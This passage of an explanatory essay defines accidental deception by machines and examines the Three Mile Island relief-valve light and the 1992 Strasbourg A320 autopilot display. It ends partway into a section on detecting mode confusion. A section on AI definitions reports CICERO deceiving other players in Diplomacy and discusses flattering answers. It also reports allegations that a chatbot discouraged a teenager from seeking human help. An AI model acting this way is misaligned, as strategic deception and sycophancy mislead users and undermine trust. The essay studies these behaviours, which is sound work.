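# Accidental deception by AI and automated systems

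## What it means to mislead without intent

Accidental deception happens when a machine leads a person to believe something false, though neither the machine nor the people who built it intended that. A car's fuel gauge can do this. In a common design, a float sits on the fuel in the tank, and the dashboard needle follows its height. If the float sticks halfway, the needle stays at half full as the tank empties, and the driver may set out on a trip the car can't finish. The engineers intended the gauge to be accurate, and the gauge itself has no intentions.

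The needle is a *signal*, which here means anything a person reads as information about a system or the world, such as a light, a number, a sentence or a tone of certainty. The height of the float is a *proxy*, a quantity that someone measures or rewards in place of the one that matters. Drivers care about fuel, and as long as the float rises and falls with it, they can rely on the gauge without knowing that it tracks the float.

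If the driver also remembers covering 600 kilometres since the last fill-up but trusts the fuel gauge anyway, that is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, even when the other evidence is correct. This bias matters here because a wrong signal misleads only people who believe it. Experimenters once gave pilots a false automated alert to shut off an engine. Every pilot shut it off, although they all insisted in interviews that they would not, and would only have reduced the power to idle. Psychologists call following a wrong instruction from a machine an error of commission. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person relying on it misses the problem too. A spell-checker can cause both errors, by flagging a correct word and by missing a misspelt one.

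People tend to take the easiest route to a decision, to assume that machines analyze better than they do, and to make less effort when they share a task. Reliability makes these tendencies worse, because the longer an aid performs well, the less closely people check it. A gauge that has worked for ten years will therefore mislead its owner more thoroughly than one that fails every month. Attempts to reduce this bias have had mixed results. Adding a second crew member to the cockpit did not reduce it among pilots, but making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did in another experiment. Some training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, although training for student pilots did reduce errors of omission.

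### Errors, lies and tricks

A wrong output that nobody believes is only an error. If a driver knows that the float in the fuel gauge sticks, the wrong reading deceives no one. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), in *Deception as a Bridging Concept*, make the same point about media, that neither false information nor an intention to deceive is deception on its own. So to tell whether a chatbot's false sentence was only an error or a case of deception, one has to know whether the reader believed it.

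A lie needs a speaker who does not believe what they say. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, discusses seventeen definitions of lying, which differ considerably, including on whether a liar must want anyone to believe the lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who denies cheating, though the dean already knows the truth, because the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson holds that the student lies even though he does not intend the dean to believe him. None of the seventeen definitions applies to a fuel gauge, because a gauge has no beliefs.

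Deceiving someone does not require a falsehood. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" is the encyclopedia's example of a palter, a true statement that the speaker makes in order to imply something false. Machine signals are also often true but misleading, without anyone having planned it. The stuck needle, for example, showed the height of the float correctly the whole time.

Deliberately deceptive interfaces are different again, because somebody designed them to steer people into choices they did not mean to make. A typical example is a page that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) lists lost money, lost privacy and coerced consent among the harms that research has linked to them.

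### Whether deception needs intent

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone "to believe what is false", which a gauge with a stuck float can do. Mahon objects that this definition is far too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive anyone who glanced at it.

His entry adds two cases about people. In the first, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no talk on Friday, says so, and Paul believes her. Chisholm and Feehan, among others, allow that a person can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Many philosophers, including Carson, disagree, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception as roughly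 "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". Without some such condition, a misunderstanding would count as deception just as a confidence trick does.

On one version of Carson's definition, a deceiver need not know the truth. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. So a system is not cleared of deception merely because it has no view on whether its sentences are true. If it is cleared at all, it is because it lacks an intention. Mahon adds that the false belief must come from evidence that the deceiver brought about. Someone who makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain has not deceived him, but someone who writes a persuasive book about them that Ben reads has. This condition applies easily to machines, since a signal is evidence in this sense.

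Biologists needed a way to separate deception from accident without relying on intent, because fireflies have few intentions, if any. When a male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes over a meadow, a female of the predatory genus *Photuris* may answer with the flash of a *Photinus* female. The male comes down to mate and she eats him. The standard account of animal signals counts this as deceptive because the flash misinforms the male and sending it systematically benefits the female. Systematic benefit replaces the intent that Carson requires. Some low-ranking male monkeys give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group, and the others flee up the trees, which keeps the stranger out. A monkey that gives the same call because it took a bush for a leopard has only made a mistake. *Functional deception* means signals that cause false beliefs and systematically benefit the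 sender, whether or not the sender has intentions.

Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* brought this idea into robotics. They wanted a robot that could hide from an enemy soldier, and they adopted Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, because it covers unintentional as well as deliberate cases. They break the process into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the mark receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the mark does. Their example is a camouflaged grasshopper. Its biology produces the colour, the colour reaches the predator's eye, and the predator takes it for rock and moss and does not attack. A stuck fuel gauge follows much the same sequence, including the change in the driver's behaviour, but it lacks the benefit, since fooling drivers does nothing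 to keep floats sticking.

Philosophers who require intent and biologists who do not both define deception to exclude accidents, so "accidental deception" is close to a contradiction for both groups.

### Definitions written for AI

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals. The paper's leading example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy* and trained to be largely honest. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Nobody at Meta had asked for this, but misleading other players helped the program win. The paper distinguishes deception from confabulation, in which a chatbot makes something up and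 unsuspecting users believe it, because a confabulating chatbot is not systematically manipulating anyone.

The difficulty is that "some outcome other than the truth" is broad. Park and colleagues include pleasing users and imitating text. Their definition of deception therefore covers a language model that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis, since the model learned to imitate what people write. Yet the model didn't learn the sentence because readers would believe it. The imitation would have scored just as well in training if nobody had ever read it. If "as a means" requires the false belief to help bring about the outcome, the knuckle case looks like an accident. A flattering answer doesn't look like one if it wins approval *because* the user believes it.

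A later survey tries to fix this boundary formally. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, describe a signaller that emits a signal *Y*, and a receiver who forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- *A* is a rational response for someone who believes *X*, within ordinary human limits;
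- *X* is out of line with what the signaller itself believes.

The last condition fits poorly in a definition that is meant to avoid mental states. It also allows the receiver's belief to happen to be true, an odd result that the survey accepts.

Chen and colleagues count a made-up citation as an error if the model invented it because it lacked the real one, even if the citation happens to impress the user. On their account, it becomes deception when the false output keeps recurring because it brings a benefit, and they propose testing whether the falsehood tracks the benefit. They apply the same standard to "bullshit", a term that Hicks and colleagues use for output that shows indifference to the truth, and don't count it as deception as long as any gain is a coincidence.

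### Machines that seem to care

Robot ethicists have debated whether machines that appear to feel are deceptive. Under a set of British principles for robotics, nobody should design robots in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) pointed out difficulties in interpreting three of the five principles. They argued that deception requires intentionally creating the false belief that a robot is a real human or animal. Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm older people, is far from meeting that definition, since it can comfort someone who knows it is not a real seal.

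The opposing argument starts from the person who holds the false belief. Carers sometimes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to bring back memories and start conversation. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it to sleep in. The toy makers did not intend this. If this is deception, then deception does not require intent, and a Paro owner who comes to think that the robot seal is fond of her is also deceived.

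Someone who shares Carson's view can reply that the example assumes what it should prove, since everyone agrees that the patients hold a false belief and the dispute is about whether to call this deception. That reply seems right about the word, but the dolls do show that intent is a poor guide to harm. A child who believes that a toy is a friend may tell it secrets without knowing where that information goes. A parent who overestimates a robot may leave it in charge of a child, although it cannot tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or about to put them in a toaster.

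Theories of deception in digital media tend to treat it as a breakdown caused by a lie or a fault, an assumption that media scholar Simone Natale questions. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) proposes the term *banal deception* for deceptive mechanisms so integral to how a medium works that people cannot distinguish them from the medium itself. Cinema viewers, for example, see movement in a series of still pictures and don't object. Natale argues that such mechanisms are older than digital media and that automation through platform algorithms and AI is making them more common.

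Narwane and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use one. Typing dots and sympathetic phrases invite people to respond as they would to another person, and people fill in the rest from their own social expectations. The makers may only want a pleasant product, but the features that make it pleasant also create the false impression. Narwane and colleagues therefore suggest that ease of use may be "the very mechanism that makes deception invisible". They also regard users as taking part in their own deception, which gives them hope that users can learn to stop contributing to it. Among other remedies, they propose adding friction to the conversation and auditing exchanges over a long period instead of checking single screenshots.

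The position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its main illustration is the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and discouraged him from seeking help from people. The allegations concern dependence more than any particular false belief, and a person can depend on a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is.

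Banal deception is partly deliberate, because someone chooses the effects it is meant to have. Natale (2021), in *E se l'inganno è banale?*, describes everyday situations in which media draw on users' perception and psychology "to achieve specific effects". A designer who adds typing dots, for example, wants the exchange to feel like a conversation. The designer may or may not also want the user to conclude that someone is at the other end, and the dots look the same in either case.

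### A stopped clock and a companion robot

A station clock has stopped at ten past four. A traveller glances up at five o'clock, thinks there is plenty of time, and misses a train. The clock deceived him in the dictionary sense, but not under Carson's definition, since nobody intended anything, or under functional accounts, since nobody gains. Park and colleagues' definition also excludes the case because the clock was not pursuing any outcome. If the stationmaster notices the fault and leaves the clock up, he allows a false belief to continue. Several definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extend deception to making someone persist in a false belief, but they still require intent, which a stationmaster who is merely lazy does not have.

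Suppose another traveller looks up at exactly ten past four. She gets the right time and catches her train, but she wrongly believes the clock is running and will rely on it again tomorrow. Checking the clock against the correct time at that minute would have found nothing wrong. A machine can likewise give the right answer and still leave people with a false idea of how it got there, so a signal has to count as information about the system as well as about the world.

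The companion robot is harder to classify. Its maker might never claim that it has feelings, but still sell it after the maker's own trials show that most buyers will come to think it cares about them. Philosophers distinguish what a person directly intends from what the person foresees and accepts, which they call oblique intention. If oblique intention is enough for deception, the maker deceives buyers even by Carson's standard. If only the maker's purpose counts, and that purpose was to sell a comforting object, the maker misleads buyers without deceiving them.

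On functional accounts, whether the robot is deceptive depends on why people pay for it. If they keep paying because they think the robot cares, the false belief benefits the company, and the design will survive for that reason, whatever the company intended. If they would enjoy the robot just as much after learning how it works, the belief is a by-product. Whether Park and colleagues' phrase "as a means" applies depends on the same fact about the customers. The same robot could therefore be deceptive in one market but not in another. Sorell and Draper would not call it deceptive in either, since nobody takes it for a human or an animal.

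### The working definition

From here on, *accidental deception* means a false belief caused by a system's signal when neither the designer nor the system aimed to produce that belief. Carson would call this "misleading", and readers who prefer his term can substitute it without changing the meaning. The broader word, "deception", is more practical for AI because people usually discover the false belief first and learn only later, if ever, whether anything aimed to produce it.

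The working definition does not determine who is at fault. A company may be at fault for an accident, and it can be legally liable for a misleading statement without proof of intent. The definition also leaves some cases of silence unclear. Chisholm and Feehan count deliberately keeping someone from learning a truth as deception, for example by hiding part of the newspaper. An alarm that fails to sound meets the working definition if people take the silence to mean that all is well. It is less clear whether it does if they never think about the danger.

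"Aimed at" is the least precise part. A designer aims at a false belief if that belief was the purpose of the signal or a step the purpose depended on. Foreseeing the belief does not settle whether the designer aimed at it, and the maker of the companion robot remains a borderline case. The phrase is even less precise for a trained system. If training rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people approve of some answers only because they are misled, their false beliefs have helped shape the model even though no engineer asked for this. Whether that counts as an aim depends on what the model has learned to do, and a few wrong answers are not enough to determine that.

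## The valve light at Three Mile Island, 1979

A panel light is a simpler case than a trained model because it has no learned goal. On 28 March 1979, a light went out in the control room of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators took this to mean that a valve on the reactor's cooling system had closed, but the valve had stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Part of the reactor core melted, and the reactor never ran again. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the average extra radiation dose to people in the area was about a sixth of a chest X-ray, with no detectable effects on health.

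### What the light was wired to

The core of this kind of reactor sits in a steel vessel full of water. Pumps circulate the water in a closed loop between the core, which heats it, and the steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam turns the turbine. The water in the loop is far hotter than ordinary boiling water, but it stays liquid because the plant keeps it at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure falls too far, the loop water boils too, and steam cools the fuel much less effectively than liquid water.

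A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top, and the cushion shrinks or grows as the water in the loop expands or contracts. If the pressure climbs too high, the pilot-operated relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out through a drain pipe, like the valve on a pressure cooker. The valve should close once the pressure drops. If it doesn't, the operators can shut a backup, the block valve, which sits between the pressurizer and the relief valve.

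In a pilot-operated valve, electricity powers a solenoid, an electromagnet that moves a small pilot valve, and the pressure in the system then moves the main valve. The panel light was on when the solenoid had power and off when it did not. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, which came from an inquiry President Carter ordered, the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve.

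The light showed the command sent to the valve, so it was accurate as long as the valve worked. Anyone who tested it on a working valve would have seen it go out each time the valve closed. The light always meant the same thing, unlike a display whose meaning depends on a mode. Its fault was more like that of a software agent that reports an attempted action as done.

### Why the plant had installed it

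The light was a safety improvement. On 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident, staff were testing Unit 2 at zero power when an electrical failure caused the relief valve to open. According to the NRC's record of the event, *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, the operators did not realize the valve was open because the control room had no indication of its position. The valve closed when power returned four minutes into the event. The plant then changed the design so that the valve would close if it lost power, and added what the record calls "relief valve position indication" to the control room.

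The plant had added the light to keep operators from mistaking an open valve for a closed one, but it showed only whether the solenoid had power. The record contains no reason for this choice, but the 1978 failure suggests one. The valve itself had been sound and the fault was in its electrical supply, so a light on the solenoid would show whether a later electrical fault was holding the valve open. Adding a light to an existing circuit is also easier than fitting a sensor to hot, pressurized pipework. However, the light could not show that a valve had jammed.

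### How the accident began

Just after four in the morning, the feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down within two seconds. The water in the loop grew hotter and expanded because less feedwater was carrying its heat away. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel kept decaying, so the fuel still gave off about 6 percent of its earlier heat. That was enough to damage the core if cooling failed.

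The pressure soon fell, and thirteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve should have closed. Its solenoid lost power and the light went out, but the valve stayed open. Shift supervisor William Zewe, foreman Fred Scheimann, and operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were handling the emergency, and they assumed the valve had shut. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it wasn't giving them any useful information.

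In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity. The operators deliberately released some of this through a drain line because they believed, based on a second instrument's reading, that the reactor had too much water.

### A full tank above an emptying core

No instrument in the control room showed how much water covered the core. According to the NRC, one had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer. This is a good proxy as long as the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of the pressurizer, because any water in that tank then means the rest of the loop is full.

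The water level in the pressurizer began to rise 48 seconds into the accident, because a pump was adding water faster than the open valve let it out. About a minute later the steam generators boiled dry, so the water in the loop heated up again and expanded, which raised the level further. After five and a half minutes the pressure was so low that the loop water began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor vessel and up into the pressurizer. The proxy had now reversed, and the level was rising because the core was losing water.

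Two large emergency pumps had started automatically at the two-minute mark and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, which was what the reactor needed. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut one of them down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. His training had taught him to keep the system from "going solid", which means filling the whole loop, including the pressurizer, with water. Without the pressurizer's steam cushion, pressure is hard to control and the equipment may be damaged. Frederick told the investigators that the rapidly rising water level had made him think the emergency flow was too high.

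Shortly after five o'clock, the pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage to the pumps or pipes, so they had turned off all four pumps by 5:41. By 6:15 the water had dropped below the top of the core, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered.

The operators shut the block valve at 6:22. It is still unclear who thought of it. Leland Rogers, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking about the valve on a conference call. Frederick once testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and at another time that the crew had run out of other ideas. Closing it stopped the leak, but almost an hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up.

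### Why the other evidence did not help

The best clue was the temperature of the drain pipe, since steam escaping through an open relief valve heats it. One of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. Another required operators to shut the block valve when the pipe reached 130°F. But the relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was usually hot and the staff had become used to high readings. Zewe found readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just above 200°F. Under the 130°F rule, operators should have shut the block valve before the accident started.

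On the morning of the accident the pipe reached 285°F, although Zewe remembered a figure of around 230°F. He attributed the temperature to leftover heat, because he knew the relief valve had opened at the start and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. This explanation makes sense only if the valve had since closed, which he believed partly because of the light. He was therefore using the false signal to explain away evidence against it. Automation bias can persist despite a conscientious check if the person checking uses the machine's signal to interpret what they find.

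Other signs soon followed. At 4:11 an alarm sounded for high water in the sump, the low point of the containment building where leaks collect. At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank at the end of the drain pipe. Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water, but he did not know where it was coming from. He recommended switching off the pumps that were emptying the sump, since the water might be radioactive. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found the pressurizer level high and the pressure low, a combination he had never seen.

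The control room made it harder to put these clues together. The Kemeny Commission found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel and that several instruments had gone off scale. The alarm printer was running more than an hour behind.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before the accident, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. According to the NRC, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure dropped, and the operators cut back the emergency water, apparently because they trusted the level reading. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and the event did no serious harm.

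More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that if the earlier incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He wanted operators to keep the emergency water flowing until it could fully make up for the reactor's heat. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, also pointed out the danger. The Kemeny Commission found that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had passed the correct instructions on to other plants.

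Davis-Besse had shown that a rising pressurizer level could mislead a crew during a leak, and the 1978 event at Three Mile Island had shown that a crew could fail to notice an open relief valve. Three Mile Island installed the light to address the unnoticed valve but did nothing about the misleading pressurizer level.

### Sensing the valve instead of the command

The remedy for a light that shows only the command sent to a valve is to connect it to a sensor that responds only when the valve moves or steam flows through it. The NRC required this after the accident. Its *Task II.D* describes an action plan item that called on every operating plant, and every applicant for an operating licence, to provide control-room indication of the positions of relief and safety valves.

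One way to meet the requirement is to put an acoustic monitor on the pipe downstream of the relief valve. The NRC's *Issue 125* reports that reactors of this type now have one, which lets operators verify that the valve has closed. Sound is still a proxy, but steam passing through a jammed valve makes noise whether or not the solenoid has power. The control room also still receives the old indication that a close signal has been sent. With both, operators can recognize a stuck valve when the noise continues after the close signal.

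A correct indicator helps only if somebody sees it. On the morning of the accident, two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open, and two panel lights correctly showed this. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Eight minutes passed before Faust found the closed valves and opened them. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. At Davis-Besse, the light that showed whether the relief valve had closed was on a wall.

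### Instruments, training and operators

The Kemeny Commission blamed "human, institutional, and mechanical failures". It said that faulty equipment started the accident and helped to hide what was happening, and that operators left unprepared by deficient training made improper decisions that turned a minor incident into a serious one. The commission also criticized the institutions above the operators. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not include a warning that coolant would keep escaping until operators shut the block valve. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 government study had found small leaks much more likely. A Unit 2 operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company took no corrective action.

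Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Crews at both plants cut back the emergency water when they saw the same misleading level, which supports his view and points to the operators' training and instruments more than to individual carelessness. But the Davis-Besse crew shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours, despite the warning signs of a hot drain pipe and a flooded sump.

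The light alone was not enough to cause the damage. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency water. But a light that showed the valve's true position would probably have led them to shut the block valve early, which would also have saved the core. Since either correction would have been enough, it makes little sense to divide the blame between the light and the training by percentage.

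The two corrections protect against different problems. A position sensor works on every shift, however many alarms are sounding, but it monitors only its own valve. If the water had been escaping through a cracked pipe, no valve light would have shown it, and the operators would have needed to know that falling pressure can mean a leak even when the pressurizer looks full.

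## The autopilot display in the Strasbourg crash, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain during its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The autopilot was taking the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate. The A320's instruments probably showed both the command and the result correctly, whereas the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command. The official inquiry thought it quite probable that the captain had entered a number without realizing how the autopilot would interpret it.

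### Two modes in one window

A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine interprets a given input or displays a given number. The A320's autopilot had two modes for a descent like this one. In flight path angle mode, the pilot chose a slope in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window on a panel at the top of the instrument board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, "-3.3" in the window meant a downward slope of 3.3 degrees, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The window left off the last two zeros of the rate.

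The difference between the two is easy to work out. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, or about 101.3 feet per minute. At 140 knots, an ordinary speed for the last part of an approach, an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet in a minute. On a path of 3.3 degrees, it therefore has to lose

14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 14,180 × 0.0577 ≈ 820 feet per minute.

The Air Inter flight started its descent at about 170 knots over the ground. At that speed, a 3.3-degree path would have needed a descent rate of about 990 feet per minute, while 3,300 feet per minute produces a slope of nearly 11 degrees.

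The window also showed the active mode beside the number. But the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French government's inquiry, found that the digits were much easier to read because they were three times the size of the letters. The button that switched modes was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob. An identical button right next to the knob was for showing the altitude in metres.

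The mode button also changed how the autopilot steered. It paired vertical speed with heading, the direction the nose points, and path angle with track, the direction of travel over the ground. A pilot who wanted to steer by heading also had to use vertical speed mode.

### The last 58 seconds

The crew had planned to approach Strasbourg from the other direction, using a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. When the controller warned them of a delay, they switched to an approach without that vertical guidance. The captain told his co-pilot that the descent angle would be 3.3 degrees. The controller then gave them headings to fly. Air Inter's procedure was to select track and path angle mode before the turn back towards the runway. The Commission of Investigation suggested that the captain may have delayed this because heading mode made it easier to follow the controller's instructions.

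The turn brought the aircraft out to one side of the approach path. While both pilots were correcting this, the captain started the descent from 5,000 feet, at the right distance from the airport. The autopilot took about 20 seconds to reach a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The captain noticed that the speed was too high and, 28 seconds before the impact, extended the airbrakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft. Twelve seconds later he said that they would have to watch the descent, but he did nothing to stop it. One second before the impact, a synthetic voice called "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground. The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300 feet, according to RVS's synopsis, *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

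The inquiry timed the descent at 58 seconds. The FAA gives about 45 seconds, which is close to the time left before impact once the descent rate had passed 1,000 feet per minute.

### What the inquiry could and could not establish

The flight recorders did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both modes and compared the results with the recorded flight. The steepest angle a pilot could select was 9.9 degrees, and even that produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. An autopilot also starts to level off as it nears its target rate. In the simulation, this happened at about 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and 1,965 in path angle mode. In the recorded flight, it happened at about 2,250. In the French text of their report, published by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the investigators conclude that vertical speed mode was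 "almost certainly" active.

The simulation could not show what the captain believed. In the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the commission says that it could not establish the reason for the high rate of descent with certainty. It considered two kinds of human error quite probable. The captain may have thought he was in path angle mode because he forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button. Or he may have intended to use vertical speed and absent-mindedly dialled the number from his briefing. Only the first is *mode confusion*, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

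The commission did not rule out a third explanation, a fault in the panel, but called it very improbable. Airlines had reported such faults, and the autopilot on one other A320 had settled three times at a rate different from the one shown in the window. If that happened near Strasbourg, the display was false and the pilots had entered the right number. One of the two more probable explanations must therefore be correct for the crash to count as a case of an accurate display misleading people.

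Even under the first explanation, the window may not have caused the captain's false belief. If he forgot to switch modes, he already thought he was in path angle mode when he reached for the knob. He then saw the digits he expected, which gave him no reason to change his mind.

### Why the crew did not notice

Several instruments showed the steep descent. The needle of the vertical speed indicator went to the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, pilots had to read the rate from two digits. The indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. On an aircraft, amber means the crew will need to act later, while red calls for immediate action, so the commission questioned whether amber was urgent enough for this situation.

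The flight director, a pair of crossed bars on the main screen that guide the pilot, was also reassuring. The bars meet in the centre when the aircraft is following the selected path, and they were centred during the descent because the autopilot was flying exactly the descent set on the panel. A pilot who believed he had selected 3.3 degrees would have taken this as confirmation.

The main screen showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. Air Inter's crews learned to check every panel setting on that screen, but they couldn't check this one there. The screen also showed the active mode, with a white box around it for ten seconds after each change. But a pilot could read the letters only when looking within about two degrees of them, and both pilots were concentrating on their sideways position. The navigation screen showed a detailed map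 to help with that, but no side view of the descent.

The commission also criticized the crew. The pilots left out many of the announcements Air Inter required, and neither compared the aircraft's height with its distance from the airport. At one of the points where the procedure set a minimum height, they were already about 550 feet too low. Both were new to the A320, and they had never met before that day's flights. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations*, the captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and their poor teamwork was one of the main factors in the accident. The captain's use of the airbrakes fits the pattern of automation bias, since he corrected the excess speed without asking why the aircraft was gaining speed on autopilot.

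The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. International standards required the system on some aircraft, and about 95 percent of those had it, but French rules did not require it. Air Inter had taken part in trials in the 1970s that produced many false alarms, and it had not fitted the system to its A320s.

A computer simulation showed that the first useful alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. Crews take 5 to 6 seconds on average to react, and the autopilot would have needed another 7 to stop the descent. The commission considered this calculation too simple. It thought the pilots would almost certainly have ignored the real alarm if Air Inter had marked its charts to warn of false ones on this approach. The pilots would very probably have reacted, in its view, if the airline had trained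 them to climb at every alarm and had adjusted its procedures to avoid false ones.

### The same mistake on other flights

Other crews made the same mistake, which strengthens the case against the display. The French report describes an Air France A320 on approach to Düsseldorf whose captain intended to descend at 3 degrees. After about 30 seconds the ground proximity alarm sounded, and he saw that the aircraft was in vertical speed mode and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. It came within 630 feet of the ground. The airline studied the incident in July 1990, but neither Airbus nor the aviation authorities heard of it before the Strasbourg crash. Near San Diego, the crew of another aircraft, very probably also an A320, selected 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3 degrees and noticed the error in time.

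About two months after the crash, an Air Inter captain approaching Nantes noticed his speed rising and realized he had forgotten to change modes. He pressed the mode button, evidently expecting that to solve the problem. But when a pilot switches to path angle mode during a descent, this autopilot takes the aircraft's current slope as its new target, up to a limit of 9.9 degrees, instead of changing "-33" to "-3.3". The descent therefore stayed almost as steep. The captain saw that the speed was still rising, looked again and set the angle to zero.

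These incidents make it hard to blame the confusion on two inexperienced pilots who worked badly together. They do not show how often pilots confused the modes, because no one counted the approaches on which pilots chose correctly, and the BEA warns that its list is probably incomplete. The commission concluded that the panel's design made this kind of error more likely, though it could not prove that the design caused the Strasbourg accident.

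### Changes to the display

A month after the crash, the Commission of Investigation endorsed a warning that the French authorities had sent to A320 operators about confusing the two modes. From April 1992, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the aircraft. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission asked for two changes to the A320: the panel should show the target unambiguously in the units pilots normally use, and the main screen should show the target too. The commission also wanted certification rules to consider how likely people are to make errors with a design.

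Airbus's later display includes the two zeros that the old one left out, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300", which pilots are unlikely to read as an angle. The old window was just as accurate, but pilots had to notice a decimal point or some small letters to tell the modes apart, and a pilot who already felt sure of the mode had little reason to look for either.

Tests before the A320 entered service had not revealed the problem. Observers noted 81 errors by test crews on 50 real flights and 16 on 20 simulator flights. None pointed to confusion about the modes. However, the surviving records do not show which modes the crews used, so the crews may rarely have tried the combination that later caused trouble.

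### Searching for mode confusion by computer

A test flight covers one sequence of events, so a crew may never encounter the sequence that leads to confusion. Computer scientists have proposed searching all the sequences instead. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) treat mode confusion as a kind of *automation surprise*, in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. They describe both the cockpit automation and the pilot's understanding of it as finite state machines. A finite state machine is a list of something's possible states and the rules for how each event moves it from one to another. For example, a bedside lamp with a push switch has two states, on and off, and one event, a press, that moves it between them.

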